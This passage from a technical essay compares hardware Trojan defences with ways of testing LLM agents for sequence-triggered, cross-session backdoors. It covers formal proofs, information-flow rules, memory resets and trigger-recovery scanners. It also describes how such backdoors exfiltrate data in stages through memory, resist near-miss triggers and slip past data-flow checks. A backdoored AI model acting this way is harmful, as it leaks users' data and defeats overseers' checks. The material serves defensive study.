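A tester could make the same comparison for an agent by giving two copies the same request but different memories. However, memory is supposed to affect an agent's answers, so a difference in their answers would not by itself indicate a backdoor. Duque Antón and colleagues leave processors to future work because a processor's results also depend on earlier inputs. In this respect, an agent is more like a processor than an encryption circuit. The comparison makes most sense for decisions that memory should not affect. For example, a company might require that no memory entry can authorise the agent to send a file to an outside address.

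### Why language models are harder to check

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible inputs of 100 tokens, compared with 2^32 states for 32 flip-flops. But solvers can sometimes handle even larger numbers of cases. The largest circuit in the experiments of Cruz and colleagues has 7,809 flip-flops and about 10^2350 possible states, and their combined method produced a test for it in 38 seconds.

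Circuits and transformers differ more in how their parts depend on each other. Most gates in a circuit have only a few inputs, so fixing a few signals can settle the values of many others. In a transformer, each token can influence every later one through long sums of products. A model with 8 billion weights does about 8 billion multiplications per token. If each multiplication took just 1,000 gates, the circuit for one token would have about 8 trillion gates, compared with 451 in c880. A full check would need another copy of the model's circuit for every token the agent writes.

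Theoretical results support the same conclusion, but they are easy to overstate. In 2017 Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* that verifying simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They still verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Tripakis points out that the problem ordinary solvers handle is also NP-complete. Those solvers routinely handle formulas with thousands of variables.

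Some questions about neural networks are undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer them correctly in every case. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers forward from one input to the next, can simulate any computer program, so no general method can decide whether such a network will ever reach a given state. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that, for an idealised type of transformer, it is undecidable whether any input makes the network give a chosen output. With fixed-width arithmetic the problem becomes decidable, but in some cases the time required can still grow exponentially or worse.

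The undecidable cases rely on inputs of unlimited length or numbers of unlimited precision. A deployed model has neither, so in principle a long enough search would settle any question about a single context. This doesn't hold for an agent with unlimited external memory, which Schuurmans showed can simulate a universal computer. Even then, undecidability means only that no method works for every agent. A tester may still be able to prove something about a particular agent, especially if its developers designed it to make such a proof possible. But an attacker can hide the trigger with cryptography, so that finding it would require breaking a cipher.

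### A proof about the weights

Suppose a verifier could prove that, for every context up to the maximum length, a model never writes a tool call that sends a file's contents to an outsider. This would rule out that payload for every trigger, so the tester would not have to find the trigger or know whether there was one.

A requirement that the model "never" makes the harmful call would in theory fail even for a clean model, because ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero. The property would have to concern the model's most likely output or limit the probability of the harmful call. A limit of one in a billion per session might be acceptable, but it is a weaker guarantee, and the deployed agent would have to use the same sampling settings as the proof.

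A proof for one session also has to extend to many. The natural method is induction from a symbolic starting state, which means proving that the next session is safe whatever the memory contains. But some memory entries would lead a clean model to send the file, such as a genuine note that the user wants a weekly report emailed to an accountant. The verifier would therefore need an invariant describing which memories are legitimate. The count of 6 raised the same difficulty, but a legitimate memory is much harder to define than a number no greater than 5.

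Published proofs about transformers concern narrower properties. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved, for models with up to three layers that classify the sentiment of a review, that limited changes to the numbers representing one or two words would not change the label. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of proof to deeper networks and to attacks that can replace every word with a synonym.

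These proofs cover only sentences close to a given one. A backdoor trigger need not resemble any sentence the verifier starts from, so a model could pass every such check and still contain a backdoor. Pham and Sun came closer to the problem in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). For small image classifiers, they tried to prove that no trigger of a limited size would work on more than a chosen share of images. Limiting the trigger's form makes the problem manageable. A comparable limit for an agent would have to cover words, file names, tool results and their order over several sessions.

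Interpretability may help to shorten proofs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved minimum accuracy levels for small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list, and found that a better understanding of how a model works allows shorter proofs. But a minimum accuracy of 99.9% would not exclude a backdoor, since the trigger could be among the remaining 0.1% of inputs.

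A proof can also be correct but apply to a different model from the one deployed. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) review backdoors in a network's structure rather than its weights, such as an extra branch that a compromised compiler inserts. They describe formal verification as promising but limited by scale and complexity, particularly when the compiled model differs from the original definition. Inspecting the structure by eye is not a dependable substitute, since only 37% of professional reviewers in a user study they cite noticed an added branch.

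Rounding can create a similar gap. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues reported adding a backdoor to an image classifier that a supposedly exact verifier missed completely because it calculated with rounded numbers. A guarantee therefore has to cover the arithmetic of both the verifier and the machine that runs the model, as well as the model's equations.

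### A proof about an extracted state machine

Since a network may be too complicated to verify, researchers have tried replacing it with a simpler machine that behaves the same way. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this for networks that decide whether a string follows certain rules. Their program feeds chosen strings to the network and groups histories that seem to have the same effect on later answers, and each group becomes a state of the simpler machine. It then looks for strings on which the network and the machine disagree, and uses them to refine the machine.

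Model checking an extracted machine is easy because it may have only a handful of states, but the machine may not match the network. In the 3-bit example, suppose the extractor never tests a sequence with more than seven enabling events. Every observed output is correct, so the extractor can't distinguish one history from another and builds a machine with a single state. A solver can prove that this machine never produces a wrong output. The proof is valid for the extracted machine but not for the network, whose counter fires on the eighth enabling event.

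Knowing an upper limit on the number of hidden states would solve this in principle. If the tester knows that the counter has at most eight states, no state is more than seven steps from the start, and the 65,536 input sequences of eight cycles are enough to reveal any wrong output. For an agent whose memory has eight relevant states and whose sessions can each be one of 100 kinds, the tester would need up to 100^8, or 10^16, different runs, and would have to repeat them because the agent's output is partly random. The tester would also be guessing that the attacker used no more than eight states.

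An extracted machine is more useful for finding a backdoor than for ruling one out. If it contains a path to a forbidden action, the tester can replay that path on the real agent and see whether the action occurs. Weiss and colleagues used this method to find errors in recurrent networks that had scored perfectly on their test sets. A false alarm wastes only some of the tester's time, but if the machine lacks a path that exists in the real agent, the tester may wrongly conclude that the agent has no backdoor.

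### A proof about the surrounding program

The surrounding program that carries out the model's tool calls can also refuse them. It is ordinary software, and its designers can choose rules simple enough to verify. The proof can then cover any text the model might output, so it doesn't depend on the model's weights.

Take the rule that data read from a file must never reach a network tool. The program can enforce it by attaching a mark, F, to any text that file contents might have influenced:

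1. Everything the file tool returns carries F.
2. Once the model's context contains text marked F, everything the model writes in that context carries F, including tool calls and memory entries.
3. A memory entry keeps its mark when a later session reads it.
4. The program refuses any network call that carries F.

The rule holds over any number of sessions, by induction. The invariant is that all text influenced by a file carries the mark F. This is true at the start, when no file has been read and memory is empty. A file can influence new text only if the model has marked text in its context, and then the new text is marked too. Storing text doesn't remove its mark, so every step preserves the invariant. The fourth rule then stops the file's data from leaving through the network tool. The verifier has to track only a few marks and doesn't need to represent the possible texts.

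Dai and colleagues' main program would fail under this rule. The agent could still write its first record and later copy the target data from a file into memory, but the new entry would carry F. When a session with network access loaded that entry, the program enforcing the rule would refuse the final call. The same would happen if the trigger had 50 steps or the agent waited a year between them. The backdoor would remain in the weights, but the rule would work even if nobody knew what activates it.

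Researchers have built such systems, mainly to stop malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tracks such labels and checks each action against fixed policies. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One writes a short program to carry out the user's request, and the other reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard set of agent tests, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection.

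A sequence-triggered backdoor is harder to defend against than the attacks these systems mainly address, because the model that plans the work may itself be malicious. It could recognise a trigger in the user's request and write a harmful plan. Separating the two models wouldn't prevent this. The rules on data and tools would still apply to the plan, so the guarantee depends entirely on those rules.

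The rules can also make an agent much less useful. In a system that loads all of its memory into every session, one saved note about a file would block network calls in every later session. The operator could keep marked and unmarked memories apart, or let a person approve particular transfers. The proof would not cover approved transfers, and a backdoored agent could try to make a harmful one look routine.

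### When the property leaves something out

Chip designers have already run into the problem of proving the wrong property. A New York University patent gives the example of a check that protects the register holding a secret key. An attacker can copy the key into a second register, connect the rest of the circuit to the copy, and corrupt the copy. The proof still succeeds because the protected register never changes, but the chip uses a false key. A leak check that looks only for outputs equal to a key bit has a similar gap, because a Trojan can output the opposite value and reveal just as much. The patent adds checks for both cases.

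An agent can get around a rule in more ways than a chip can. If the rule covers the network tool but the agent can also run programs, one of those programs could open its own connection. If the software searches outgoing messages for copied passages instead of marking everything the model writes, the model could paraphrase the file. It could also choose between two harmless web pages based on the file's contents, revealing one bit per visit. The second and fourth rules above prevent this, because the model wrote its choice of page after reading the file.

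Some routes for leaking data lie outside the formal model of the system. Duque Antón and colleagues criticise earlier formal checks for depending on a description of a particular payload and for being unable to detect leaks through side channels such as power use. An agent that can't use the network could similarly persuade its user to paste the data into a website. The data would leak even though a proof that the software sends nothing would still be correct.

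A rule about data flow would also not stop other payloads, such as deleting a file or writing faulty code. The counting backdoor of Imu and colleagues produces wrong reasoning and wrong answers, which no restriction on tools would prevent.

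## What can be learned by setting or clearing the agent's state?

If a backdoor's progress through its trigger sequence is stored somewhere the tester can edit, the tester can set it to a late stage and observe what the agent does, without waiting for the earlier events. The tester can also erase the stored progress and see whether the agent behaves differently. Chip testers routinely set stored state, and chip designers have proposed clearing it as a defence against undetected Trojans.

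### Writing state into a chip

A chip with scan access has a test mode that links its flip-flops into one chain. In this mode, every clock cycle moves each bit one place along, so a tester can load any pattern of 0s and 1s. The tester then runs the chip normally for one cycle, returns it to test mode, and reads the new contents as they come out of the end of the chain.

The 3-bit counter from the hardware example gives a wrong value of S when its count reaches 7. Starting from zero, a tester has to make a = 1 and b = 0 occur seven times before the error appears. With scan access, they can load 111 and check S immediately. The counter has eight states and four possible inputs, so 32 one-cycle tests cover everything it can do. This is why Liu and colleagues could treat a sequential trigger as a series of combinational ones.

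The shortcut works only if the counter's flip-flops are on the chain. An attacker who adds a counter at the factory has no reason to connect it, and connecting it would make the chain longer than the design specifies. The tester can still use the chain to produce a = 1 and b = 0 on demand, but has to do so seven times. This works only if the hidden counter keeps its count while the tester loads each new pattern.

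### Writing state into an agent

An agent's state is in one respect easier to set than a chip's, because anyone who runs the agent can edit the places where a backdoor could store it. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so a backdoor in the weights can record its progress through the trigger sequence only in material that the model will process again, such as a conversation, a memory entry or a file. A tester can invent a conversation or add a memory entry, then run a single turn or session.

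The tester chooses the memory m and the input x, then records the output y and the new memory m′. With eight relevant memory states and 100 kinds of session, 800 sessions cover every combination once, whereas a tester who cannot set the state needs 10^16 runs.

To test their main cross-session backdoor, Dai and colleagues ran each of its five steps in 100 separate sessions that began with the correct record and any collected data already in memory. They also trained versions of each model with one step left out, replacing that step's training examples with harmless ones. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models, in per cent.

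| Step tested | All steps trained | First record left out | Collection left out | Sending left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the first record | 95–100 | 0 | 78–100 | 89–100 |
| Wait for file tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collect the data | 95–98 | 95–100 | 0 | 94–98 |
| Wait for network tools | 99–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Send the data | 98–100 | 100 | 98–100 | 0 |

The models trained without the first step never reacted correctly to the initial trigger, so a tester who knew the trigger and typed it in could have concluded that the backdoor didn't work. But once the experimenters put the record in memory, the same models collected the data in at least 95% of sessions and sent it in all of them. Setting the state can therefore expose later steps even when the initial trigger doesn't lead to them.

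Single-step tests can also make a backdoor look more reliable than it is. Multiplying the five single-step rates for Llama-3.1-8B gives 96%, but the model completed the whole program in only 82.7% of runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 88% and 71.7%. The single-step tests took each model's most likely output, while the full runs sampled, which may account for part of the gap. In a full run, the agent also works from records it wrote itself, which may be less tidy than the ones the experimenters supplied. Supplying clean records helps a tester because the backdoor is then most likely to appear.

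### When the tester does not know what to write

Setting the agent's state lets a tester skip the wait between events, but the tester must still search for the right record if its format is unknown. Dai and colleagues knew exactly what their backdoor's record looked like. It contains the current stage and the initial trigger, a random string of five characters. If the characters are all lower-case letters, there are 26^5, or about 11.9 million, possible strings, so a tester who had guessed everything else about the record might still need millions of sessions to find the right string.

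A tester may not even recognise the record when reading it. In the "time bomb" of Salem and colleagues, the model hides its state inside ordinary-looking output.

Other kinds of state are much easier to reproduce. To test for a trigger based on conversation length, a tester can paste in a few thousand tokens of almost any text and then ask for one reply. To test for a trigger based on the turn number, they can invent nine uneventful turns and check the reply on the tenth. The backdoor of Zhang and colleagues responds to a fairly ordinary word in the model's own earlier answer, and a tester can write that answer too. Testing 20,000 common words one at a time would take 20,000 short conversations for each harmful request. Putting 100 of the words in each invented answer would reduce this to 200 conversations, provided the backdoor still reacted to its word among the others.

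A tester might also take the record from the agent's own logs. If they contain a memory entry that nobody can explain, the tester can copy it into a series of fresh sessions and offer different tools in each. With ten tools, it takes 10 sessions to try each tool alone and another 45 to try every pair. If the entry were the first record of Dai and colleagues' program, a session with file access would very probably reveal the next step. The tester doesn't need to know what the entry means, and the method could work on entries that a person would dismiss as clutter.

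### Incomplete and altered triggers

The search would be shorter if a backdoor also responded to something close to its trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that simple backdoors often do. They trained models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a prompt contained a particular five-token marker. They then made fragments of zero to five tokens drawn at random from the marker, 100 for each length, and added them to new prompts.

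A single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. Some models responded to text with a similar meaning, and others to one particular token. For Gemma, a vertical bar was enough. The trigger begins and ends with a bar, so if each bar is a separate token, a randomly chosen token will be a bar 40% of the time, which could explain most of Gemma's activation rate. Because part of a trigger can activate a backdoor, a scanner may not need to recover the whole trigger.

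Chain-of-Trigger, by contrast, almost never responded to an incomplete chain, probably largely because of its training data. Qiu and colleagues included examples that trained the agent to back out when the next cue never arrived or when a cue appeared before the ones that should have preceded it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a training set in which each example contained either the trigger or no trigger.

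An attacker can therefore train a model not to respond to near-miss triggers. The two studies used different models, tasks and triggers, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in their results comes from this training. Covering every near miss also becomes harder as the number of cues grows. Three cues have six incomplete combinations, all of which Qiu and colleagues tested, but ten cues have 1,022, before counting different orders. The model may generalise correctly from a sample of these, but the attacker cannot easily check that it has.

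Training an agent to back out may also give testers a new sign to look for. When a chain was incomplete, backdoored AgentEvol-7B and Qwen3-8B backed out every time. Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 57% of runs that had the first and third cues but not the second. An agent that turns back whenever a shop page contains a certain phrase behaves oddly, even if it never does anything harmful. The main results don't include how often a clean model turns back from the same pages, so it is hard to say how useful this sign would be.

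In the cross-session tests by Dai and colleagues, the closest case to an incomplete trigger was a run with no initial trigger. At the main program's highest false activation rate, 7.3%, 40 such runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one backdoor action. At Llama's rate of 1.3%, the same chance would require about 230 runs, each lasting five sessions. If the true rate is zero, such runs will never produce a backdoor action.

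Dai and colleagues do not report whether their backdoor accepts a slightly wrong record. If the first two characters of the string were enough, a tester would have to try only 676 possibilities instead of 11.9 million.

### Resets and scrambled inputs in chips

A defender who cannot find the trigger can try to prevent the hardware from recognising it. Waksman and Sethumadhavan, in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2011), proposed this for chips whose designers may be malicious. They assume ordinary testing can show that a chip works correctly for some number of cycles, typically a few million. Their defences try to ensure that the chip can never distinguish the conditions it meets in use from those in testing.

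One defense against hardware Trojans that count time is to switch each untrusted part of the chip off and on at intervals shorter than the testing period. The processor saves its place in the program, loses power for a few cycles, and carries on. Losing power erases any count held in ordinary flip-flops. A timer short enough to finish between two resets would already have gone off during testing.

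Main memory stays on during a reset, so a Trojan might try to save its count there. Waksman and Sethumadhavan reply that this would be an incorrect write, which testing would have caught. Memory that survives a loss of power, such as flash, is a more serious problem if an attacker has hidden some inside the chip. They suggest switching the suspect unit off and on until any hidden flash wears out, or inspecting a few copies of the chip under magnification.

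A small trusted circuit can guard against Trojans that wait for a secret value by combining each input with a random number before the untrusted unit receives it. A matching circuit reverses the change afterwards. This is simple for parts that only move data, but for parts that calculate, the change must still be reversible after the calculation. If a unit squares x, for example, the trusted circuit can send it xy, where y is random, and divide the result, x²y², by y². Where no such method exists, the fallback is to buy the same unit from several designers and compare the units' outputs.

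To counter Trojans that wait for a sequence, the trusted circuit reorders events or inserts dummy ones. Suppose a memory controller has a backdoor that activates after 50 reads and writes in a particular order. The circuit can swap some of them if that doesn't affect the program. If swapping would change what the program does, the circuit can add reads from random addresses instead.

The attacker could respond by designing a Trojan that tolerates such changes, but it would then also respond to near-miss triggers, which makes it easier to set off in testing. Waksman and Sethumadhavan give an example in which testers can run 2^20 random tests, and the trigger is a series of 21 inputs that must still work with one dummy anywhere among them. They put the chance that testing misses this trigger below one in a billion. That seems too low if each input is a single bit, because 23 of the 2^22 possible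 series of 22 bits would match, and the tests would miss the trigger about 0.3% of the time.

In simulations of seven standard programs, all the defences together slowed the processor by just under 0.9% on average. The largest slowdown from any one method on any program was about 3.4%. Resetting the chip every 10 million cycles did not slow it significantly, and resetting it every million cycles slowed it by about 0.3%. In *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, Waksman (2014) later combined these defences with a search of the design for suspicious circuits and a monitor that looks for payloads while the chip runs.

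### Limiting use by the amount of testing

In *Private Circuits III*, Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert (2016) turned the relationship between testing and use into a numerical guarantee they call testing amplification. The tester picks a random number t′ between 1 and t, tests the device t′ times, and then uses it at most n times, where n is much smaller than t.

Suppose a Trojan fires on the device's kth use, counting tests as uses. It passes all t′ tests and still fires during the n uses that follow only if k is between t′ + 1 and t′ + n. The manufacturer has to fix k without knowing t′, which is chosen uniformly at random from t possible values. At most n of those values put k in that range, so the chance that the Trojan passes the tests and later fires is at most n/t. With up to a million tests and 1,000 uses, that chance is at most 0.1%.

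Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018) explain in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* how redundancy strengthens the guarantee. A small trusted circuit sends each task to λ groups of three devices and takes a majority vote. The bound becomes (4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉, where ⌈λ/2⌉ is λ/2 rounded up. With five groups and the numbers above, it is 0.004³, or about 6 in 100 million. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of their first theorem in 2020, so the constant in the 2018 paper may be out of date.

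The guarantee also has to cover an attacker who waits until testing is over and then sends a secret input. The trusted circuit therefore splits each input into three shares that each look random on their own, and gives one to each device in a group. A device cannot recognise a secret input from its share, or tell a test from real use.

Bronchain and colleagues built a prototype that encrypts data at 2.3 megabits per second. They estimate that a system with 13 groups could encrypt a gigabit after seven days of testing, with at most a 2^-89 chance of a wrong output. This estimate appears to assume connections 20 times faster than the prototype's.

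In *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues (a different team from MERO's) point out that the 2016 design must stop working once it has been used half as many times as it was tested. Their own design has no such limit. It compares the outputs of 12 copies of the original circuit, and after T tests it either catches the Trojan almost certainly or limits the share of wrong outputs to the order of 1/T. But the circuit must have no state that changes over time, and its inputs must be independent of one another. An agent with memory fails both conditions, because its state changes and the messages in a conversation depend on one another.

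### What carries over to agents

The guarantee n/t could in principle apply to an agent whose backdoor counts sessions. An operator might supervise the agent for a random number of sessions, up to 10,000, and then use it for 100 before wiping its memory. If the two periods looked alike, the chance of the backdoor first firing in use would be at most 1%. However, the operator could instead wipe the memory before putting the agent to work. Chips need the random supervision period because nobody can be sure of erasing a hidden counter in a chip.

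Splitting the input doesn't help with backdoored weights, because the chip scheme ensures that untrusted devices follow a trusted design. If that design is the backdoored model, the devices will reproduce the backdoor.

Scrambling is also harder with text, because the model has to understand its input to be useful. A second model could paraphrase each message, which would probably destroy a trigger made of five random characters. But any accurate paraphrase would keep the three conditions in one of Dai and colleagues' other programs (negative earnings, negative cash flow and halted supplies). An operator could shuffle unrelated emails or search results, but not the turns of a conversation, and shuffling would not stop that program anyway because it accepts its conditions in any order. Dummy sessions would disrupt only a backdoor that cannot keep its state through unrelated input.

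Resets are the chip defense that carries over best to agents. If an operator wipes all of an agent's state after every 50 sessions, no backdoor can depend on a longer sequence, so a test should run for at least 50 sessions, just as a chip test should last at least as long as the interval between resets. But a chip's timer will go off in any test that is long enough, whereas an agent's trigger may also need particular events to occur in those 50 sessions.

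A reset also has to clear the state that stores the backdoor's progress. The table shows what four common measures would do to each kind of carried state. The entries follow from how the designs work and are not experimental results.

| Carried state | New session | Memory wipe | Summary in place of the full text | Software restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues in the conversation | Removed | Survives | Survives if the summary repeats them | Survives if the conversation reloads |
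| Conversation length or turn number | Removed | Survives | Mostly removed | Survives if the conversation reloads |
| Memory entry | Survives | Removed | May survive | Survives |
| Saved file, email or earlier output | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Counter in added program code | Survives | Survives | Survives | Removed by default in Ding and colleagues' design |

Summaries are the least predictable measure. They tend to drop odd details, so they might lose a meaningless string. But if the backdoored model writes the summary, it could copy its own record into the text. A separate, trusted model would be safer, though it might still preserve a record that looks like a useful fact.

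### Paired runs

Setting or clearing the agent's state can help a tester find a backdoor. The tester copies the agent's full state, then runs one task several times from that copy, changing at most one thing each time. The tester keeps everything in one run, starts a new session in another, empties the memory in a third, and replaces the memory or conversation with a summary in a fourth. If a suspicious action disappears when the memory is emptied, something in the memory contributed to it. If the action still occurs with empty memory but not in a new session, the conversation is the more likely cause.

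Suppose the memory holds Dai and colleagues' record and the stolen data, and the next session has network access. The agent should almost always send the data with this memory in place and should not send it with an empty memory, so a few pairs of runs would make the difference obvious. If the harmful action appeared in only 5% of runs with the memory in place, the tester would need 59 such runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

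The tools available in the session matter as much as the memory. Without network access, the backdoored agent would wait and do nothing suspicious, with or without the record. The tester therefore has to repeat each comparison with different sets of tools. A comparison made before the backdoor has written anything will also show no difference.

As with the two-copy comparison of chips, a difference is suspicious only if it involves something the stored state should not be able to change.

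Once the tester has found a harmful difference, further runs can locate its cause. If one of 64 memory entries is responsible, deleting half of the remaining candidates in each round will find it in six rounds. This fails if the action needs two entries and they are in different halves, because neither half will produce it alone. Deleting one entry at a time takes 64 runs, but will identify every entry that the action needs. A backdoor that kept two copies of its record would defeat this method too, since deleting either copy alone would change nothing.

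Attacks that need several memory entries already exist for agents with clean weights. *MemPoison* (2026) compares openly malicious entries with entries that cause harm only when the agent retrieves several together, or when a later trigger appears. The openly malicious entries were the easiest to stop, and checks on what enters memory worked mainly against them. No single type of defence covered every stage of an attack.

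### What clearing costs

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of restricting memory mostly as a defence against poisoned memory, not backdoored weights. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups these defences by whether they act when the agent writes to memory, when it reads from it, or just before a stored entry affects a decision. A complete wipe is cruder than any of these, since it also removes everything the user wanted the agent to remember.

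*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes what agents lose under narrower restrictions on memory. One defence stores the user's messages but not the agent's replies or tool results. This keeps an attacker's email out of memory, but completely breaks tasks in which the agent must recall its own earlier work, such as a plan lasting several weeks. Another defence stores nothing from a session in which the agent has opened the inbox, so the agent also forgets legitimate contact details and preferences it found there.

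The first of these defences would probably stop Dai and colleagues' main program, because the agent could no longer save its progress. But if the initial trigger arrived in a user's message, the defence would store that message. The agent might then try to restart the program in every later session, which would at least give a tester more chances to notice it.

Safety instructions have far fewer drawbacks than clearing the agent's memory, but they are a poor substitute for it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested a reminder, placed both before and after the user's request, not to save rules from outside sources or act on stored rules that might disclose information without the user's explicit confirmation. The reminder greatly reduced poisoning through images and PDFs, but had less effect on poisoning through plain text. It made almost no difference to later sessions once the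 harmful instructions were in memory. *Hidden in Memory* found that protective prompts helped, but not for every model or against attacks adapted to them. At least two of these prompts did not interfere with ordinary requests to remember something. An attacker who controls the weights could also train the model to ignore such reminders.

*MemSecBench* (2026) also tests whether an agent can recover after its memory has been poisoned, which most earlier evaluations do not test. Such a recovery would not remove a backdoor in the model's weights.

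Dai and colleagues recommend closing every channel between sessions that handle sensitive tasks, including shared files as well as memory. They say this isolation still needs to be evaluated, both for how well it works and for how much it reduces the agent's usefulness. Their five-session test would be a natural place to start. Wiping the memory completely between sessions should stop the main program almost by definition, provided the agent has nowhere else to save its record. It is much less clear how often the record would remain if the memory were summarized instead, or how much ordinary work the agent could still do after a wipe or a summary.

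## Can a backdoor be found without activating it?

A hardware Trojan's circuitry is on the chip even if its trigger never occurs. Chip researchers have detected Trojans that never fire during testing by measuring the power this circuitry uses when its inputs change, and by tracing its wiring in the chip's design. A dormant backdoor is likewise always present in a language model's weights, and some methods try to find it there. Other methods recognise a backdoor only once it has begun to act, which can still be early enough if the sequence has several visible steps.

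### Extra power use in a partly active Trojan

Side-channel analysis can look for a backdoor in a chip without activating its payload. It measures physical effects, such as the small pulse of current a logic gate draws whenever its output switches between 0 and 1, and compares them with those of a clean chip. A trigger that needs eight rare values at once may almost never fire, but some of the eight signals still change often during testing, which causes gates inside the trigger to switch and draw current.

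The difficulty is that a Trojan may have only a few gates among millions, and chips made to the same design differ from one another anyway. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra (2016), in *MERS*, designed tests that make the Trojan's share of the activity larger. They measure this share as

relative switching = extra switches caused by the Trojan / total switches in the clean circuit

MERS uses the same bit-flipping search as MERO, but counts how often each rare node switches to its rare value between consecutive tests, with a target of 1,000 switches per node.

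This makes the Trojan more active, but it also increases switching in the rest of the circuit. In the benchmark circuit c2670, the maximum extra switching that an eight-signal Trojan caused in any one test rose on average from 12.2 to 18.7, while total switching rose from 516 to 645. Huang and colleagues therefore reorder the finished tests. One version always picks the remaining test that differs from the previous one in the fewest bits, which limits switching in most of the circuit. Another simulates every remaining test and picks the one with the highest value of 5 × (rare switches) − (total switches).

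The experiment covered eight circuits, with 1,000 randomly placed eight-signal Trojans in each, and measured sensitivity as the highest relative switching in any test. Without reordering, MERS was on average 19% more sensitive than random tests. Reordering by bit differences raised the average gain to 108%, and reordering by simulation raised it to 97%. One circuit with a gain of 349% accounts for much of the 108%, and the median gain is about 53%. The two reordered versions were on average 41% and 39% more sensitive than MERO's tests.

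These results all come from simulations that counted switches. Real measurements are also affected by noise and manufacturing differences. Huang and colleagues expect MERS to work on Trojans that count rare events, but they report no separate test of this. It is plausible because a counter's flip-flops switch each time the count advances, long before the count triggers the payload.

A language model's internal activations are the closest equivalent to a chip's supply current. A tester who has the weights can read them exactly, without measurement noise. However, every change to the input alters the activations, so the tester has to work out which differences come from a backdoor.

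### Logic that almost never matters

Static analysis examines a design without running it. FANCI, a tool by Waksman and colleagues, looks for wires that rarely affect the signals they feed, since a trigger must almost always leave those signals unchanged. For each input, it computes a control value, the share of truth table rows where flipping that input changes the output.

A small circuit in *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) shows the calculation. The clean circuit outputs 1 only when d1 and d2 are both 1. The Trojan makes the circuit ignore d1 when t1 and t2 are both 1. The table gives the output for all 16 combinations of the four inputs.

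| | d1 = 0, d2 = 0 | d1 = 0, d2 = 1 | d1 = 1, d2 = 0 | d1 = 1, d2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 = 0, t2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| t1 = 0, t2 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| t1 = 1, t2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| t1 = 1, t2 = 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |

Flipping t1 changes the output only when t2 = 1, d1 = 0 and d2 = 1. Two of the 16 entries meet this condition, one with t1 = 0 and one with t1 = 1, so the control value of t1 is 2/16, or 0.125. The control value is also 0.125 for t2, 0.375 for d1 and 0.625 for d2. With 32 trigger inputs instead of two, the control value of t1 would fall to about one in 8.6 billion.

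FANCI combines the control values of all the inputs to a signal, for example by averaging them, and flags the signal if the result is below a cut-off. A higher cut-off catches more Trojans but also flags more harmless logic, which engineers must inspect. FANCI flagged every Trojan in a public benchmark collection, but *DeTrust* showed that checks limited to one clock cycle's logic can miss triggers that work across several cycles.

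Nobody could write out a language model's truth table, but a tester could estimate something like a control value for a memory entry by changing the entry in many sessions and counting how often the agent's actions change. However, sampling cannot distinguish a rate of one in 8.6 billion from zero, and many harmless entries, such as a note of the user's birthday, also almost never affect the agent's actions. This method would also have the weakness that *DeTrust* exposed, because an entry that only moves a backdoor from one stage to the next may have no visible effect in the session where the tester changes it.

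### Recovering a trigger from leaked training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose models often responded to fragments of a trigger, built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It relies on memorisation. A model trained on poisoned examples can often reproduce some of them, including the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
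2. **Find repeated strings.** It removes duplicates and standard text, groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share, and keeps runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings, and the largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
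4. **Classify the model.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten sequences. If at least one sequence changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The first step worked well on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini. The models reproduced poisoned training examples more accurately than clean ones, and the examples they reproduced most often all contained the trigger.

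The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is present. For a candidate x, it is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures attention, the weighting that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt paid them little attention, so A is low for a real trigger.

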